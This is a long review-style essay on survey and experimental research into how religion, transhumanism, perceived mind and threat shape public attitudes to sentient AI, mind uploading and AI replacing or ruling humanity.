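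This result is the reverse of what the image-of-God argument would predict, but it fits Kahane's view that humans would be less significant if God existed. A believer can think that humans matter enormously to God and also that they are small and unreliable next to him. Which thought comes to mind may depend on the question. Researchers have failed to replicate other well-known experiments that briefly reminded people of God, so this result calls for some caution.

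Other research also finds believers who are comfortable with AI. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence*, which studied students in Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that more religious students are more willing to say they trust AI. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians' feelings about AI were moderate and slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers' feelings were the most intense and varied, a difference that averages would not show.

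### Why trust does not imply moral status

These findings are compatible with the research on fear and moral care because they concern a different attitude, trust in advice. People can trust an adviser if they think its advice is good, whether or not they grant it moral status. Many Christians treat the Bible as their highest moral authority without worrying about the welfare of a printed copy. They can similarly regard a chatbot as a useful source of moral guidance without believing that it can be wronged.

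Believing that AI has no soul may even make it easier to use, because someone who sees a chatbot as a tool need not worry about disturbing it at midnight or owing it something in return. A religious person who asks AI for moral advice every day could therefore still score very low on the moral care scale. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Karataş and Cutright asked participants whether AI deserves moral concern, so their results cannot show how often this happens.

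Surveys by Barna Group, which studies American Christians, found that people can both trust AI and worry about it. Christian Daily International's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that most practising Christians have this fear but use AI anyway. They use it more often than most Americans do, according to Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* reports that 48% trust it to help them grow spiritually. These Christians worry about AI replacing God, not humanity. A secular questionnaire about AI successors would miss this concern, although believers may consider it the more serious one.

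Trust may still matter for one kind of succession. An AI could take over humanity's leading role without anyone granting it moral status, because people kept following its advice. Religious people who regard a chatbot as a moral authority could contribute to this while believing that nothing can replace a creature made in God's image. But people who ask for advice don't always follow it, and Zheng and colleagues found that religious people consult AI in addition to other sources.

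### Beliefs about the end of the world

Many religions also teach something about how human history will end, which could affect how believers respond to the prospect of AI ending it. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime.

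The researchers measured five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much personal control people have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each participant to read about one kind of global risk. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) lists five kinds: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal, and technological, such as unregulated AI. Participants said how severe the risk was, how much harm from it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

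UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the world would end soon saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. This contradicts the common assumption that such people stop caring about the future. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk. But those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures, presumably because they doubted that a government could or should prevent something God had planned. People who felt they had some personal control over the end were more willing to accept dramatic action.

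Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were especially likely to believe that God would bring about the end of the world and that it would lead to something better. Across the sample, people who expected a good outcome tolerated more risk yet supported more extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they expect a utopia afterwards and believe they have a part to play in bringing it about. This might explain both results, since people who believe they have a part to play have reason to act and not to despair.

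These beliefs predicted responses even after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. So two people who score the same on a general measure of religiosity could react very differently to a warning about AI if one thinks God has already decided how history ends and the other thinks God has left it to humans.

The results apply to global risks as a whole and may not hold equally for AI. With five kinds of risk, only about 280 people would have read about technology, and unregulated AI was one example of a technological risk. A reader thinking about job losses or fake videos would have had no reason to consider prophecy.

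Low support for prevention also does not imply acceptance of AI successors. A Christian who opposes emergency measures against AI may be confident that God will never let machines inherit the earth. Someone who looks forward to the end of the world because Christ will return is not hoping for a world that belongs to AI, and might see an AI that claimed humanity's place as an enemy foretold in prophecy.

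## Transhumanist attitudes

Transhumanists often hope that technology will free people from death, as many religions promise to do. They may want this for humans and still object to being succeeded by machines. To find out whether people who favour changing humans also favour AI that replaces humans, researchers would need to ask the same people about both. Most have asked only about enhancement, mind uploading or the singularity.

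### Approval of enhancement

Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024) developed a five-item scale of "transhumanist orientation" in *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*. Each statement in their *Transhumanist Orientation Scale* (2024) begins "I believe people should", and respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7. The statements are about cloning to extend life, gene therapy against ageing, uploading one's mind to a supercomputer before death, nanotechnology that enhances human abilities, and using technology "to evolve humankind".

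The researchers gave the scale to 6,840 people, nearly all of them members of fandoms. Star Wars fans averaged 4.8, furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) 4.5, and anime fans 4.1. A comparison group of 327 students at a university in east Texas averaged 2.9. Brooks and colleagues note that the students came from a particularly conservative part of the country, so the gap may reflect politics as much as science fiction.

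Respondents' support averaged 4.9 for evolving humankind, but 3.7 for uploading and 3.4 for cloning, both below the midpoint. Ratings of uploading correlated at between 0.49 and 0.60 with ratings of the other four technologies, so many people who want better bodies do not want to be uploaded.

The scale is reliable (Cronbach's alpha = 0.87), but Brooks and colleagues say it needs further validation, and they did not relate it to views on AI. The statement about evolving humankind comes closest to succession. A successionist who sees AI as the next stage of evolution could agree with it, but so could someone who only wants future generations to be healthier.

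### Uploading a mind

Laakasuo and colleagues' 2023 study of cosmic mattering reused a story about a scientist who uploads his mind. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues had given versions of the story to 952 people in four earlier studies, reported in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018). Participants then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

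The table shows the change in approval, on a seven-point scale, associated with each one-point increase on three other seven-point scales. The models control for somewhat different variables, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Participants | Interest in science fiction | Moral purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | 0.10 | −0.25 | not reported |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | 0.24 | −0.27 | not measured |
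| 221 visitors to the same library | 0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| 303 Finnish students online | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

Moral purity is the belief that decency and chastity matter to right and wrong. Sexual disgust is how disgusted people say they would be by, for example, overhearing strangers having sex. Surprisingly, sexual disgust predicts opinions about computers. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo says his group has repeated this result "over and over again" but cannot explain it.

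Participants did not find the scientist's actions very disgusting, with average ratings below 3 out of 7. Disgust has featured in this debate before, as when Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, openly appealed to it in condemning such technologies.

These results suggest that some opposition to uploading has little to do with humanity's place in the universe. Even religious opposition may partly reflect concerns about purity. In the first Finnish sample, each point of religiosity was associated with 0.18 points less approval, but this fell to 0.01 when the researchers controlled for purity and other moral values. In the American sample, however, religious people still disapproved more after controlling for purity. Someone who dislikes uploading because it seems unclean might not mind an AI that never had a human body.

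Laakasuo and colleagues also tested whether the form of the successor matters. They randomly assigned people to read that the scientist transferred his mind into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and expected more tolerance of the android and the chimpanzee. Approval did not differ reliably, and they concluded that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. But only about 40 people read each version, so the experiment would probably have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The successor began as a human in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether people would prefer him to an AI with no human past.

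In another experiment, the researchers varied whether the scientist's heart kept beating and whether the story described how he felt inside the computer. Neither made a difference. Readers may have assumed he was conscious in every version, since he always wakes up.

It matters whether participants think the scientist survives uploading, because a copy that replaces a dead man is much closer to an AI successor than the same man living on after the upload. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemn suicide approved more of uploading, and infer that people see uploading as extending life. However, they describe their suicide questionnaire as one on which high scores mean approval of suicide. If they scored it that way, people who accept suicide actually approved more of uploading, which would fit the view that the scientist killed himself. Either way, the relationship was no longer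 significant after they controlled for moral values.

People who were more anxious about death also approved of mind uploading somewhat more, although this relationship was no longer significant when the researchers added sexual disgust to the model. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo and Rodríguez Hannikainen, 2021) found that Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, predicts approval too. Perhaps some people like uploading because they hope to live forever. An independent AI would not extend their lives, so they would not have the same reason to welcome it.

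Approval also depends on whom researchers ask and about what. In the 2023 study, participants were slightly favourable towards the scientist, with an average approval of about 4.2 out of 7. Yet Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, found general opposition to mind uploading in a nationally representative survey of 1,099 US adults. The participants who rated the scientist were mostly atheists or agnostics, who tend to be more favourable. They were also judging one man's decision about his own brain, which people can tolerate without wanting the technology to spread.

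Interest in science fiction is one thing that approval of uploading has in common with more positive views of AI, since fans also expect future AIs to have more of a mind. But this would connect the two attitudes only weakly. If interest in science fiction correlated at 0.3 with each, and nothing else linked them, the correlation between them would be

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

### Feelings about the singularity

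Researchers define "singularity" differently. Brooks and colleagues describe it as a digital world where posthumans can live forever. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving. Only the first definition includes a future for humans.

Coelho and colleagues surveyed 159 Americans. They measured fear of the singularity with seven statements, such as "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality", and general feelings with four, such as "Technological singularity makes me feel good". On scales from 1 to 5, fear averaged 3.4 and positive feelings 2.6. Participants also rated the likely consequences, including more jobs and more loneliness, and said whether they saw AI in general as good or bad and safe or dangerous.

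People with more positive feelings about the singularity tended to have much more positive attitudes to AI (rank correlation ρ = 0.57). The correlation was about the same for expecting good consequences (0.58), and weaker for expecting bad ones (−0.35) and for fear (−0.30). Some of this is close to circular, because a person who thinks AI is good will feel better about having much more of it.

The sample is large enough to show that the relationship with positive feelings is real, and its true size is probably between about 0.46 and 0.67. Weaker relationships are much less certain. More religious people expected worse consequences from the singularity (ρ = 0.21), but the true figure could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.35. The correlation between religiosity and attitudes to AI was 0.07, with a plausible range of about −0.09 to 0.22. Coelho and colleagues conclude that religiosity did not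 influence people's sentiments, but a sample of 159 is too small to rule out effects as large as many of those found in research on religion and robots. Such effects are even harder to detect because nearly half the participants were not at all religious and 82% placed themselves between the far left and the political centre.

The researchers also built a statistical model in which fear and feelings shape people's expectations, which then shape their attitudes to AI. In this model, greater fear predicted more positive attitudes (a total effect of 0.32), the opposite of the simple correlation. This is probably because fear and positive feelings are strongly negatively correlated (ρ = −0.58). Estimating the effect of fear alone requires comparing people who feel equally good about the singularity but differ in how much they fear it, and a sample this small contains few such people. The positive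 effect is therefore poor evidence that frightening people would make them like AI.

None of these questions concerned enhancement, so the study cannot show whether transhumanists look forward to the singularity. The questions also did not cover who should be in charge afterwards. Someone who feels optimistic about self-improving AI may picture it curing diseases under human control.

### Bans on enhanced humans, hybrids and sentient AI

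One survey did ask the same people about several kinds of possible successor. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,232 US adults in late 2021. Of those with an opinion, 57.7% supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, 63.4% a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 64.6% a ban on robot-human hybrids. On average, about 15% answered "No opinion" to these questions. If that share was the same for each question, roughly 49%, 54% and 55% of the whole sample supported the bans.

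More people wanted to ban enhanced humans and hybrids than sentient AI, by six or seven points. These gaps are probably too large to be chance, though the difference between enhanced humans and hybrids could be. If people preferred successors continuous with humanity, one might expect the opposite order, because an enhanced human is still human and a hybrid is partly human, while a sentient AI need have no human past. The result fits the Polish finding that anthropocentric people grant less moral status to a man with an implant in his skull.

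Disgust might help explain this, if mixing flesh and machinery bothers people more than a machine on its own does. People may also feel more threatened by changes to humans, which could affect their own children, than by feelings in a computer. These figures don't support the expectation of some transhumanists that the public will find human transformation more acceptable than AI successors.

But the figures are weak evidence against a preference for continuity, because a sentient AI is not necessarily a successor. Pauketat and colleagues defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, which a household robot could have while still obeying humans. In fact, 80% of respondents with an opinion said that AIs should be subservient to humans. Some people may also have seen no need to ban sentient machines because they thought them impossible. Enhanced humans are easier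 to imagine, and people could oppose them for ordinary reasons, such as medical risks or the advantage enhancement would give the rich.

People could support a ban on sentient AI for the AI's sake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose call for a moratorium on artificial experience partly inspired these questions, worries about creating machines that suffer. But concern for AIs was probably not the usual motive. Pauketat and colleagues averaged support for the three bans into one score, which was unrelated to moral concern for sentient AIs. In the 2023 survey, people who supported the bans more strongly showed less concern for how AIs are treated.

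A small minority could also account for the gap between the bans. If everyone who wanted to ban sentient AI also wanted to ban hybrids, only about 7% of people would have treated the two differently. The rest might be for or against new technology in general. Another question in the 2021 survey did seem to show that respondents valued a connection to humanity, since they felt more moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains than for AI video game characters (3.33 versus 2.46).

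Nobody had to choose between the three, either. If humanity were going to be replaced anyway, someone who wanted to ban all three might still much prefer its successors to be enhanced humans who remembered having been ordinary people.

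## Whether perceived mind and threat explain more than worldview

A person's worldview only roughly predicts how they feel about AI, and a simpler explanation might do better. People may judge an AI much as they would judge a stranger, by whether it can suffer, whether it is kind and whether it is dangerous, which they can do without any view about humanity's place in the universe.

If this explanation is right, belief in human significance should add little to predictions of whether a person accepts AI successors once researchers know how much mind and danger that person sees in AI. Acceptance would then depend mostly on what the successors were like.

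### Respect for sentient AI and support for banning it

In the AIMS survey, 3,500 US adults answered questions about sentient AI, in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% supported giving them legal rights. Yet 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

One would expect people who rank humans far above machines to oppose both respect for AI and its development, and people who would welcome AI successors to favour both. Many respondents must fit neither description, since majorities supported respect for AI and a ban on its development. Perceived mind and threat offer a simpler explanation, because people can believe that AI deserves respect if it can suffer and also that it shouldn't be built if it might be dangerous. In 2023, 48% of respondents agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

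Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 66% supported a ban on sentient AI in a further wave in late 2024. They give 62% for 2023, so the 69% figure presumably comes from the additional survey that year. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, reports another wave in 2025.

In 2024 the researchers also surveyed 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for many AI experiments. Only 57% supported the ban. They saw less mind in AI than the nationally representative sample did (41 out of 100, compared with 46), felt less threatened by it and showed less moral concern for it. They were also more liberal and less religious. If religion were a major obstacle to concern for AI, the Prolific group should have shown more concern. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and the demographic differences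 the researchers examined explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern.

### What predicts expectations about sentient AI

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, analysed the answers of 2,401 people from the main 2021 and 2023 waves. Respondents imagined a future where sentient AIs were widespread and made six forecasts about it, each on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they thought humans were more likely to use AIs as research subjects (3.4) than to treat them cruelly (2.8).

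The table gives standardised coefficients (β) for four of the forecasts. Perceived mind is how strongly people believe today's AIs can think and feel. Anthropomorphism is the tendency to see consciousness, intentions or emotions in robots and computers. Coefficients in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Predictor | Humans will treat AIs cruelly | AI welfare will be an important issue | Advocacy for AI rights will be necessary | Reducing AI unhappiness will be important |
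|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Techno-animism | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Perceived threat | 0.05 | (−0.03) | −0.06 | (0.03) |
| Conservative politics | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Not being religious | 0.08 | (0.02) | 0.04 | (0.03) |
| Variance explained by the full model | 22% | 35% | 40% | 27% |

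Perceived mind predicts all four forecasts better than religion does. Perceived threat does no better than religion, so these results support only part of the simpler explanation.

They also don't show that perceived mind matters more than worldview. The survey had no question about whether humans are unique or superior, so nobody could compare that belief with the others. Techno-animism, which has the largest coefficient in the table, is itself a worldview. Someone who agrees that "artificial beings contain a spirit" is making a claim about what the universe is like, just as a Christian does in saying that only humans have souls.

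Anthropomorphism is hard to tell apart from perceived mind, because one question used to measure it was whether the average robot has consciousness. Anthropomorphism correlated at 0.68 with perceived mind and 0.75 with techno-animism. These three strongest predictors may largely reflect one belief, that machines have inner lives, and that belief could come from a person's worldview.

People who saw more mind in AI expected both more cruelty to AIs and more concern for their welfare, so we can't infer what people want from what they expect.

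### Kindness, feelings and a human body

In the experiment reported in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, 1,163 Americans chose which of two AIs it would be more wrong to harm. All 11 features the researchers tested affected their choices. Besides moral judgement and a human-like body, the strongest effects came from expressing emotions, which raised an AI's chance of being chosen by 22 percentage points, and from recognising emotions and cooperating with humans, which each raised it by 18. Trying to avoid damage raised it by 12 points, and acting without human control by 11.

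Four of the five strongest features concern how an AI treats people or responds to them. The researchers suggest that humans see AI as a threat and so grant it moral concern only if it seems to mean well. That would explain why an AI's cooperation mattered more than its avoiding damage to itself, even though avoiding damage hints that it can be hurt. But the researchers did not measure how threatened participants felt. Expressing emotions may also have mattered because it suggests that an AI has feelings, whether or not it is kind.

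Participants had to pick one AI from every pair. Someone who thinks it is never wrong to harm a machine could still pick the kinder one, and so make the same choices as someone who wants robots to have rights. The experiment therefore shows how people rank the AIs, but not how much they care about any of them. Worldview might affect how much they care without changing the ranking.

This order may partly reflect human-centred thinking. A human-like body raised an AI's chances of being chosen by 9 points more than a robot-like body, although body shape does not affect how kind an AI is. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half had picked AIs with features that made them seem more human. People also associate moral judgement and emotion with humans, so someone who treats humans as the standard of value would make similar choices.

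### Separating sentience from autonomy

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people that tested whether an AI's sentience and autonomy affect people's reactions to it differently. Participants read about an artificial assistant called Corion. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room. In the autonomous version, it turned itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. Two of the experiments also included a version with both abilities and a version with neither.

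In the experiment that varied only sentience, reading that Corion had feelings raised ratings of its mind by about 45 points out of 100. But it raised agreement that fairness applies to AIs by only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and had no reliable effect on views about how people should treat AIs. In the two larger experiments, reading that Corion had feelings slightly increased both kinds of moral concern.

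If moral concern depended mainly on perceived mind, such a large change in perceived mind should have changed moral concern more. It may not have done so because participants rated Corion's own mind, while the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general. A reader could accept that Corion enjoys a breeze without thinking differently about any other machine.

Autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did. The autonomous Corion led people to see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, while the sentient Corion did so in only one of three. Autonomy never reliably changed support for bans on sentient AI and related technologies. Sentience increased support in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in the third.

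This does not mean that fear of AI has no influence on support for bans. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and perceived harm correlated at 0.51 with support for bans. Even if fear were responsible for that whole correlation, we would expect autonomy to raise support by only

0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14

standard deviations. The observed rise was 0.12, which is very close, but with 254 participants it could easily be chance.

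### Doubts about perfect imitations

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments, with 3,455 participants in total, which suggest that people do not judge minds by behaviour alone. Participants imagined interacting with AIs that they could not distinguish from humans by behaviour, appearance or function. On average, they rated even the most advanced of these AIs about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee.

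Ratings rose when experts endorsed the AI's consciousness, when participants formed an emotional connection with it, when it had a physical body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The largest increase came when the AI had gradually developed from a human being and kept that person's memories. So an AI's origin seems to affect how much mind people see in it, even when its behaviour is the same. People may therefore find it easier to see minds in the successors many transhumanists want than in AIs with no human past.

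The low averages also hide wide disagreement, with many participants rating the more advanced AIs very low and others rating them very high. Since participants read the same descriptions, the difference must come from the participants themselves. Worldview could explain it, but so could experience with chatbots, a liking for science fiction or different ideas of what "conscious" means.

Some research seems to contradict this scepticism. In a University of Waterloo news release, the psychologist Clara Colombatto says that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who use such tools more often are more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. These findings could be compatible with the scepticism, because someone who thinks ChatGPT is about as conscious as an ant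 still attributes some consciousness to it.

### What AI researchers and the public believe

If perceived mind and threat drive attitudes to AI, groups that agree about AI minds should have similar moral views, and groups that see more danger should want more restrictions. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) provide a rough test in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and recruited 838 US adults, analysing responses from 825 of the adults. They asked about AIs with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be such an AI.

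The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance that such AIs would exist by 2100, with a median of 70% among researchers and 60% among the public. More of the public (59%) than of the researchers (46%) thought that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it. And 41% of the public, but only 17% of researchers, said developers should never build AIs with subjective experience.

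The survey also covered whose welfare deserves protection for its own sake. The table gives average agreement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Whose welfare | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.84 | 1.85 |
| Animals | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| Corporations | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| AIs with subjective experience | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| AIs without subjective experience | −0.58 | −1.08 |

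The pattern mostly fits the simpler explanation. AI researchers and the public have similar expectations about AI minds and give similar ratings to AIs with subjective experience, while the public sees more danger and supports restrictions more strongly. But a comparison of two groups is weak evidence, and AI researchers have professional reasons to oppose limits on their work.

The table also shows that perceived mind cannot fully explain the ratings, or at least that asking respondents to assume an AI has a mind is not enough to make them rate it like an animal. Stipulating subjective experience raised AIs' ratings by 0.7 points among the public and 1.2 among researchers, but left them roughly level with corporations and far below animals. People may think that animals feel more than an AI would, they may not really believe in the AI's experience even when asked to assume it, or they may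 give AIs less weight because they are machines.

Only 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AIs with subjective experience, whereas 57% of the AIMS survey's Prolific respondents supported a global ban on sentient AI later that year. Both groups came from Prolific, so the wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap. The AIMS percentages also leave out people with no opinion.

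### How controlling for perceived mind can hide worldview

Worldview can affect attitudes to AI by affecting whether people see a mind in it. Pope Leo, for example, holds that no AI could ever be conscious, and a Catholic who accepts this on his authority will see no mind in a robot, however it behaves. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made a similar argument on secular grounds.

A diagram can show two routes from belief in human superiority to moral concern for AI. The first is a single arrow from the belief to moral concern. The second has one arrow from the belief to perceived mind and another from perceived mind to moral concern.

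Suppose that the straight arrow has a strength of zero, so the belief affects moral concern only through the upper route. If β is −0.5 from the belief to perceived mind and 0.6 from perceived mind to moral concern, the total effect of the belief is

−0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30

If the regression leaves out perceived mind, the coefficient for the belief will be this −0.30. Adding perceived mind will reduce it to zero, because the regression will then compare people who see equal amounts of mind in AI, which blocks the upper route. Worldview still matters in this example despite the zero coefficient, because anyone who came to believe in human superiority would end up caring less about AI.

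This reasoning assumes that belief in human superiority comes before perceptions of AI minds. The order would be reversed if people stopped believing in human superiority because they became convinced that chatbots have feelings. Perceived mind would then influence both the belief and moral concern, and leaving it out of the analysis would overstate the importance of worldview.

Controlling for perceived mind can also distort the estimate of belief's direct effect. For example, science fiction might make people see more mind in robots and also care more about them for other reasons, such as fondness for particular characters. If so, people who firmly believe in human superiority but see a lot of mind in a robot are more likely than most believers to be science-fiction fans. When researchers compare believers and non-believers who see the same amount of mind, the believers will include more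 fans. They will therefore seem more caring than their belief alone would make them, unless the researchers also control for science fiction.

These problems weaken some of the evidence against worldview. The small coefficients for religion in the AIMS forecasts come from a model that already includes perceived mind, anthropomorphism and techno-animism, and religion could influence all three. Similarly, ratings of mind and soul accounted for about two fifths of the link between anthropocentrism and the robot Sophia's moral status, so controlling for them would remove much of that link. But such controls can't explain every weak result, because Pauketat and Anthis entered religion into their analysis before any attitudes to AI, and it still made almost no difference.

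Simple correlations avoid the problem because they don't control for other variables. Perceived mind correlated at between 0.44 and 0.51 with the AIMS forecasts about AI welfare, rights advocacy and unhappiness. Anthropocentrism correlated at −0.27 with the moral status that Polish participants granted Sophia and at −0.35 with American participants' moral care for robots. Perceived mind is the better predictor here, accounting for roughly 19% to 26% of the variance, against 7% to 12% for anthropocentrism. However, the outcomes were different, and perceived mind has an advantage because the questions about it mention machines. Some of its predictive power may also come from worldview.

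### Whether a conversation can change these views

Perceived mind may be easier to change than worldview. In one online experiment, 400 US adults read that "digital humans", exact computer simulations of people's bodies and brains, would have exactly the same capacity for suffering as biological humans. Half then gave their views on digital humans and half on chimpanzees. The first half still rated digital humans' capacity for suffering at only 54 out of 100 on average. They rated the badness of harming a digital human at 44, where 100 is as bad as harming a typical person, while the other half gave chimpanzees 84.

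Each participant then had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to argue that harming a chimpanzee or a digital human is as bad as harming a typical human. Among people who discussed digital humans, the badness rating rose from 44 to 57 and the suffering rating from 54 to 64. Among those who discussed chimpanzees, the ratings rose by only about 4 and 3 points, perhaps because they were already high.

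Some participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers, who showed them their original answers at the end and invited them to revise them if their views had changed. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and planned to question the same people again about a month later. A lasting change would be impressive, but these results show only what people said minutes after hearing one side of the argument.

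Much of the change in participants' ratings probably came from changed beliefs about whether the being could suffer, which was the subject of most of what they wrote to GPT-4o. Each extra point on the suffering scale went with a badness rating 0.65 points higher, compared with 0.12 for each extra point of intelligence. The researchers estimate that changed beliefs about suffering raised badness ratings by 5.9 points for chimpanzees and 0.6 for digital humans, but the labels are probably swapped, since the chimpanzee rating rose by less than 4 points in total. If so, these beliefs account for a little under half of the 12.5-point rise for digital humans. The rest could come from moral argument, politeness or imprecise measurement.

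Someone who stopped believing that humans rank above everything else would have reason to think more highly of both chimpanzees and digital humans, so a change of worldview should have affected ratings of both. But each group's ratings rose reliably more for the being it had discussed than for the one it had not. This suggests that people changed their minds about one kind of being, although chimpanzees are a weak test because their ratings had so little room to rise.

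The researchers did not measure anthropocentrism, so nobody knows whether it changed or whether it made people harder to persuade. They could find out by giving participants an anthropocentrism questionnaire before the conversation and again a month later. If highly anthropocentric people came to attribute more suffering to digital humans but still believed in human superiority, the conversation would have changed only their beliefs about machines. If they resisted the argument much more than other participants, that would be good evidence that worldview helps determine which beings people are willing to recognize as having minds.

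## Whether people who grant AI moral status also accept replacement

No published study appears to have measured belief in humanity's cosmic significance and acceptance of AI successors in the same people. Anyone connecting the two has to rely on a third measure, usually of the moral status people grant AI, and assume that people who grant it more are also more willing to let it replace humans.

In the nearest thing to a direct test, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who feel their lives matter in the universe approve less of a scientist who uploads his mind. The drop in approval was steepest among people who were unsure whether there is an afterlife. But the study didn't measure beliefs about humanity's significance or attitudes toward the future of the species.

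Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophers to answer about 50 questions from Torres, some about replacement by a new species. Torres explained that most of the survey assumes humanity dies out and leaves no successors, while other questions describe *Homo sapiens* turning into a posthuman species. Neither scenario covers an AI successor that was never human. No results appear to have been published.

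The discussion below the announcement shows how believers might read such questions. One reader objected that humanity will not necessarily come to an end if one of the Abrahamic religions is true. Torres agreed that nearly all world religions rule out extinction in the biologist's sense, because they teach that people have immortal souls and a part in a cosmic plan that cannot unfold without them. A devout person asked to judge a world where AIs have outlived humanity may therefore have to imagine that their religion is false, so their answer might be a poor measure of how they feel about AI.

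### Being ruled by AI

Blue Rose Research, a US polling firm, asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success, including rule by AI, which is one form of replacement. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A larger share, 72%, opposed legal rights for AI.

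Teslo points out that people were rejecting "AI gone right", since these were not scenarios in which everyone dies. Teslo thinks people sense that such a future would slowly take away the leverage they have through their work and their place in institutions. If so, they object to losing power, and would object just as much if the AI were conscious and deserved respect.

In the poll, 72% opposed rights for AI and 59% rejected a world run by AI. Assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least 31% opposed both, because the two percentages add up to 131%. At least 13% opposed rights without rejecting AI rule, though some of them may have been unsure about AI rule rather than in favour of it. On another question in the same poll, 15% were unsure whether they would like a world without work.

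The correlation between opposing legal rights for AI and rejecting AI rule could be anywhere from −0.52, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 0.75, if they overlap as much as possible. A table of how the same people answered both questions would give the exact correlation. Even then, support for legal rights is only a rough guide to whether people grant AI moral status.

Many people also distinguish between superintelligent AI existing and superintelligent AI running the world. Only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, so at least 14% rejected a world run by such agents without wanting there to be none. They may hope for something like coexistence.

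In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology-policy think tank ITIF criticises the framing of an earlier Blue Rose survey. It objects that the firm led with a "science-fiction hypothetical", reporting that 69% of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and buried the finding that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. Both results can be true. If everyone answered both questions, at least 13% were optimistic about AI and still expected a superintelligent one to do mostly harm. But ITIF has a point that people asked about a world run by superintelligence are judging something most of them have never had to consider.

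Other polls also find majorities against giving up control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten US adults wanted AI kept under human control. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 US adults read a description of superhuman AI and judged whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it. Of these adults, 65% said the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason, and 66% said the same of the potential extinction of humanity. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, hosts the results on its website.

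These two figures are strangely close, since extinction is surely worse than losing control of decisions. All six listed risks scored between 61% and 66%, so many respondents were probably expressing general wariness rather than weighing each risk. Another 23% called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. They may have thought the risk too remote to justify giving up the benefits, since few of them can have wanted humanity to die out.

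Among people who knew the most about what AI can already do, 79% called extinction a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of those who knew the least. But the least knowledgeable were also less likely to call the benefits good reasons to go ahead, so they may just have had weaker opinions in general.

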